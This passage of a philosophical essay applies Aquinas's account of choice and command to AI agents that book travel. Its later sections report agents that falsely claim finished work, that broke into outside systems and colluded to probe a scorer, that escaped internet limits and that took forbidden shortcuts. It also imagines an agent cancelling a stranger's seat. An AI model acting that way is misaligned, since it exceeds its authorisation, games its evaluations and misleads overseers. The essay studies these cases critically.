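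The will in Stephen Wang's account differs from the software's random draw, even though he says that only the person's freedom explains a choice between equally good options. The woman who picks the flight takes it for something good in it, such as a night in her own bed. When the software draws the flight at 0.3, the draw doesn't take account of anything good about flying. The model may generate a reason afterwards, but that reason would be a plan composed to fit a selection already fixed.

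Randomness earlier in the process is less of a problem. Dewan sets out three ways in which, according to Aquinas's *De malo*, one option can come to appeal more than another. One consideration may outweigh the rest, someone may happen to think of one circumstance and not another, or the person's disposition may make a thing look attractive, as anger does. The second way involves chance. The woman might take the flight because a yawn reminded her how badly she sleeps on trains, and she would still have chosen it. If a random draw early in the agent's reasoning produces the word "sleep", and the comparison then turns on sleep, the draw has affected the outcome in the same way as the yawn. Random draws in a run therefore do not rule out choice, but the draw that picks the ticket cannot itself be a choice.

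### Choosing without deciding

Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, argues that software agents choose without deciding. He calls picking an option from a menu "action determination", and thinks that every kind of agent does it all the time, while decisions are much rarer. Someone who takes a decision acts in a definite role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve those intentions. The decision also produces a piece of information, such as a signed contract for a car, which leads others to act.

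Bergstra argues that software agents seldom decide, because they can behave intelligently without keeping explicit intentions and expectations, and because it is hard to imagine them acting with authority unless they stand in for a person who has it. By his definition, which he calls "exotic", human beings seldom decide either. A driver who brakes at a red light only determines an action, but for Aquinas he still performs a human act if he brakes knowingly and willingly. Bergstra's "choosing" also requires much less than Aquinas's, since it is only a selection from alternatives.

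His argument is now weaker as a description of agents. The Rome agent writes down its goal in line 1 and its expectation in line 5. Its call is information that leads the harness to act, and the agent stands in for the woman. In 2012 Bergstra described decision taking as an advanced but accessible feature for artificial agents. However, he also requires an agent to base its actions on inspecting the records it keeps. The transplanted reasoning is relevant here because an agent that follows a record from a different situation consults its records without checking whether they apply.

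### People also misreport their reasons

A defender of the correspondence can reply that people give false accounts of their choices too. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right most often, and none mentioned its position as a reason. If the woman says she took the train for the view but really took it to save €50, she has still chosen the train.

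The reply shows that an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove there was no choice. Aquinas's condition concerns what moved the choice, and someone can meet it and still explain the choice badly afterwards. The reply also shows that the standard can't require choices to depend perfectly on reasons every time, because many ordinary human choices would fail it too.

It helps less with the positive claim. People who misreport their reasons are usually describing a choice they have already made, but lines 4 and 5 of the trace come before the booking and are the main evidence that any deliberation took place. If those lines don't explain the booking, the defender needs other evidence that something in the model compared the fares. There is plenty of such evidence for the woman, who rang a friend about the night train, waited a day, and asked whether the one-stop flight was refundable. For the agent,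 a tester would have to get it by changing the fares and running the booking again.

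## Whether a tool call is a command

Suppose the comparison of fares did settle the choice, and the agent selected the train because it was €50 cheaper. The agent still has no ticket, just as the woman in Aquinas's account has none while she sits at her kitchen table after choosing. On his view, she moves from choosing to buying the ticket through a command.

### Telling and ordering

In the first article of question 17, Aquinas says that reason can declare something to a person in two ways. It can state in the indicative, *hoc est tibi faciendum* ("This is what you should do"), and the person may agree without acting. Or it can tell him *fac hoc* ("Do this"), which moves him to act.

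The difference comes from the will, the first mover among a person's powers. Reason is a second mover and moves anything only by the will's power, so its "do this" gets its force from the choice that came before it. Enríquez Gómez and Montoya Camacho (2021), in *Imperio y causalidad en Tomás de Aquino*, conclude that without the will, reason would only indicate what to do. They also cite a parallel text, one of Aquinas's public disputations, where he says that whoever commands inclines someone to the deed, which is the will's part, and directs how to do it, which is reason's part.

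According to Davitt's *The Nature of Law* (1951), Cajetan, a Dominican who wrote a standard commentary on the *Summa* in the early sixteenth century, described command as a composite of order and motion. Both parts come from the same person when a human acts, but they may have different sources in an AI agent.

### A written plan and an executed call

An agent's plan might contain the entry "Step 3: book the night train, €160". The verb is in the imperative, but the entry does not move anything to act. The call in line 6 is a tool's name with a list of arguments. It has no grammatical mood, but it can spend €160. Aquinas uses the indicative and imperative moods to illustrate his distinction, which is about whether the declaration moves anyone.

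A tool call's power to set things in motion most obviously comes from the harness, which its programmers wrote to run text in one format and only store the rest. In the plan-first system at SAP, an executor carries out the plan itself, so a plan entry that would be only a note in another system is an instruction there. If a developer removed the booking tool, a call to it would produce only an error message.

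This explains where the effect comes from, but a command can exist without an effect, as Aquinas accepts. If the woman's phone dies as she reaches for the "buy" button, she has still told herself to buy the ticket. An effect is also not enough to make something a command. A badly written harness that bought a ticket whenever the word "book" appeared in the model's output would buy one after "she could book the train", which is only a remark.

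Developers also train the model to generate a tool call when the task is ready for action and ordinary text when it is not. A tester could look for a deeper difference by telling some agents that the booking tool is live and others that it is a rehearsal. If the first group checked the date and fare more often before calling the tool, the distinction between noting a step and taking it would matter to how the model works. That result would still not show that an act of will came before the call.

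A better answer is that a call's standing as a command depends on what people have authorised. Suppose the developer requires the woman's approval for every purchase. The model generates line 6, the harness shows it to her, and she presses "yes". Her "yes" is then the "do this", and the call was only a proposal about what she should do. If the developer switches off the approval step, the same call buys the ticket, though the model need not differ between the two runs. When a purchase runs automatically, the acts of will behind it are the woman's request and the developer's decision to let such calls through.

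On this reading, the agent supplies much of the order in Cajetan's composite, and people supply the motion. The reading works only for calls within what those people authorised.

### Whether command is a separate act

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, thought that reason gives no command after a person has chosen. Davitt sets out his argument from *De legibus*, a treatise on law published in 1612. The power that carries out an act, such as the hand, is blind, so it cannot perceive the force of a command. The intellect only proposes an object, and the will applies the power to its activity. The choice itself therefore both directs and moves, so if anything should be called a "command", it is the choice. Lex Christianorum (2011), a blog post on John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, quotes Suárez as calling a separate act of command "certainly a fiction". Gabriel Vázquez,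 another Jesuit, called it "futile".

In lectures he began giving in Rome in 1581, Suárez still accepted that a judgment follows the choice and directs its execution. His later view fits his general picture of the mind. *Law, Knowledge and Action in Suárez* (González Ginocchio, 2017) describes that picture as an intellect that arranges possible ends and a will that freely takes them up and moves the other powers. If only the will can move anything, reason cannot move the hand by a command.

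Davitt gives the Thomist reply that the two acts have different objects. Choice concerns whether to do the thing, while command concerns the ordering of its accomplishment, and only the intellect can order. John of St Thomas, a Thomist of the generation after Suárez, added that reason has to order the immediate execution, which is always a particular deed. The woman chose the night train. She now has to direct the purchase of one seat, on Thursday's departure, in her own name. She could choose well and direct badly, for instance by buying a ticket for the wrong Thursday. That is a good reason to distinguish the two acts, although Suárez could answer that picking the date is just another small choice.

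An objector in the fifth article argues that nobody can command the will, because the will cannot understand a command. Aquinas's view that a person's powers work for the whole person also answers this objection. In his account, the person both understands and commands, so neither her will nor her hand needs to understand anything.

Suárez's objection fits an agent's harness, since the booking code receives arguments but doesn't understand that anyone is ordering it to do something. If he is right, a tool call is not a command to the harness, and the question becomes whether the agent chose. This removes one puzzle about the trace, because no line has to record a choice apart from the call. But choice belongs to the will, so his view doesn't help an agent without a will. Peirats and Arteaga hold that an AI can deliberate but not command. On Suárez's view, the boundary would fall between deliberation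 and choice instead.

If the Thomists are right, the call does something that the comparison in line 5 did not. It fixes the train, the passenger and the price for one purchase, which is the ordering of a particular deed that John of St Thomas had in mind. An agent does this part of commanding about as well as a person does. However, Aquinas's reply about the hand applies to an agent only if the model and the harness form one thing, as the woman and her hand do. Engineers can replace either one and keep the other, so the pair looks more like his example of a heap of stones.

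### Giving orders to someone else

When the woman tells her brother to buy the ticket, his will carries out the command. In New Advent's text of question 17, Aquinas says that "sometimes it is another's will, when one commands another".

CCEL's *Whether political prudence is fittingly accounted a part of prudence* shows how much this requires of the brother. Aquinas says there that masters move slaves and rulers move subjects by command, which differs from moving a stone or an animal. Irrational and inanimate things do not put themselves in motion, and whether they go right depends on whatever moves them. People under orders move themselves by their free will and therefore need some rightness of their own, "so that they may direct themselves in obeying their superiors". Aquinas calls this political prudence. Ruler and subject consider the same action, but the ruler does so in more general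 terms. Aquinas compares the two to a master craft and a handicraft.

The woman's request to the agent is of this kind. She asks for "whatever is best" and leaves the particulars to it, much as she would with her brother. If she also asks for "the cheapest ticket to Rome" and the cheapest result is a coach to Rome, Georgia, neither her brother nor a good agent would buy it. This good sense does not show that the agent has political prudence, because Aquinas's distinction does not depend on how sensibly a thing follows instructions. If the agent is only moved by other people and things, its developers deserve the credit for its good sense, as a clockmaker does for a clock's accuracy.

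In Finnis's account of obedience, as Lex Christianorum reports it, a reasonable subject can treat the ruler's command as if it were his own because he can see the common good it serves. A tester could look for something similar in an agent by giving it the reason for an order. One agent would be told to spend under €300, and a second would also be told that this is all the woman has in her account. The search would then return only a €290 flight with a €25 charge for her suitcase, payable at the airport. If the second agent stops to ask and the first one books, the reason has shaped how the second agent obeys. The tester would still not know whether that agent had made the purpose its own, but an agent that ignored the reason would clearly fall short of the subject Finnis describes.

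Agents also give instructions to other agents, as an orchestrator does to its workers in the lead-agent design. If people filled these roles, the woman's order would pass through several wills. Each person would make the instruction more specific, and could refuse it or ask a question. If the models have no will, hers is the only one involved, and the orchestrator's prompt passes on her motion as a stick passes on the motion of a hand.

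The difference matters when part of an instruction gets lost between agents. Suppose the orchestrator leaves the €300 limit out of the prompt for the flight worker, which has permission to buy, and the worker buys the direct flight for €340. The prompt was full of imperatives, but the woman never willed a €340 purchase, and on this reading no other will was involved, so nobody commanded the payment. A human clerk with the same incomplete order might share the blame for not asking about the budget. If the models only pass motion along, the fault lies with whoever built the chain, and the sensible repair is a spending limit in the booking tool itself.

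If models do move themselves, the orchestrator would be a kind of ruler and the worker its subject, so we should expect more from the worker. A worker with any political prudence would notice that an order to buy a ticket didn't include a budget.

### Steps planned or reported but never carried out

Sometimes even a command people give themselves has no effect. Aquinas calls this an imperfect command, in which opposite motives pull reason both ways. He says in the fifth article that a mind that commanded itself perfectly would already be willing. Berquist's lecture notes, *Command, Use, and the Order of Voluntary Acts*, use the example of telling oneself to get out of bed tomorrow.

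Agents also fail to do what they wrote they would do, though how often depends on how soon the action follows the statement. In Yufeng Wang's poker experiment, the action came immediately after the conclusion, and the two almost always agreed. Mismatches are easier to find in longer runs. Menon and colleagues' investment agents mostly kept their green shares after stating that profit was now the goal, and Fan and colleagues' weaker models often stopped before trying to change any code.

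These two results look alike, but they differ in whether a reminder helps. Fan and colleagues' models carried on when they were given a stored plan, which suggests that without it they had forgotten what they were doing. Aquinas's person who is still in bed at nine remembers what she told herself. The investment agents had not forgotten their goal either, but something else in their context, probably the long record of earlier purchases, led them away from it. This is closer to imperfect command, though a pattern in a text is a poor sort of motive. Aquinas's wavering person sees something good in both a warm bed and a day's work.

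An agent can also report a step that never happened. Transluce, a research lab, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that the OpenAI model, which had no tool for running code, often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when users questioned it. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's were deceptive in conversations typical of ordinary use, counting more kinds of deception than false reports of finished work. Both models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates.

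A false report is not a failed command in Aquinas's sense, because a report is in the indicative and moves nothing. But it bears on his last act, use. The woman normally knows whether she has bought the ticket because she pressed the button herself and remembers doing so. The model generates "the train is booked" in the same way whether or not a ticket exists. Only line 9, a result that the harness added to the context, ties the sentence to the fact, because the model has no other access to what happened. The execution of a call is therefore outside the model in a way that the movement of the woman's hand is not outside her, which counts against pairing execution with use.

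### Actions beyond what anyone authorised

In the second kind of failure, the agent does too much. The most serious known case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

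The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in training got around a limit on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

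The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, in a simulated environment. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model, unprompted, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse, so the 29.2% rate does not describe the product that customers use.

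Imperfect command does not fit these cases, because in Aquinas's account a divided reason gives a weak order and too little happens, whereas these agents carried long sequences of steps through to the end. A closer human comparison is a servant who exceeds his orders. His master commanded only the errand, and the excess is the servant's own doing. If the agent is only an instrument, the comparison should be with a saw that drifts off the line because its teeth are badly set.

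The Hugging Face case looks different from the drifting saw. The saw has no aim, while METR describes messages, shared files and an attack that all served to find out how the scorer worked. Nobody had ordered that, so some of the direction in those runs did not come from any instruction. This was more than a malfunction, which would be unlikely to result in about 700 agents working toward one purpose.

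But a source of direction in this sense falls short of a will. Training that rewards high scores would be expected to make agents look for what earns a high score, and that tendency still serves the task they were given. Most overstepping on record seems to have this form. In office tasks set by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked. They exceeded their orders about the means but still pursued the end they were given, like a driver who is told to reach the airport by noon and drives at 180 kilometres an hour.

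The people who give the orders are sometimes partly at fault. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models still carried out the breaches, but the first question is about the configuration.

Aquinas's remark about inanimate things points the same way, since it says that whether they go right is in the power of whatever moves them. Companies have mostly responded accordingly, by pausing training and adding safeguards. This doesn't prove that the agents are instruments, because prisons also restrain people who are fully responsible for what they did. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but this doesn't show that they refused, since they may have received different messages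 or stopped earlier.

An experiment could separate the two explanations better than the incidents do. Testers could give the same task to three groups of agents, one with no limits stated, one with the limits stated, and one with the limits and the reasons for them. If the overstepping stopped once the limits were stated, the order had been incomplete, as with the worker that was never told about the €300. If it continued but the agents made no attempt to get round the limits, a poorly made instrument would be more likely. Agents that worked around the stated limits and hid it in their reports would be following some direction stronger than the order. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded shortcuts even though most versions of the tasks forbade them, which suggests that stating a limit does not completely remove the behaviour.

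Suppose the night train is sold out, and the Rome agent gets into the railway's system and cancels a stranger's seat to free one for the woman. The steps would be in good order, so the part of command that Aquinas assigns to reason would seem to be present. But her request for "whatever is best" did not extend to this, and the developer had not permitted it. Unless the agent has a will of its own, the stranger would lose the seat without anyone having commanded the cancellation.
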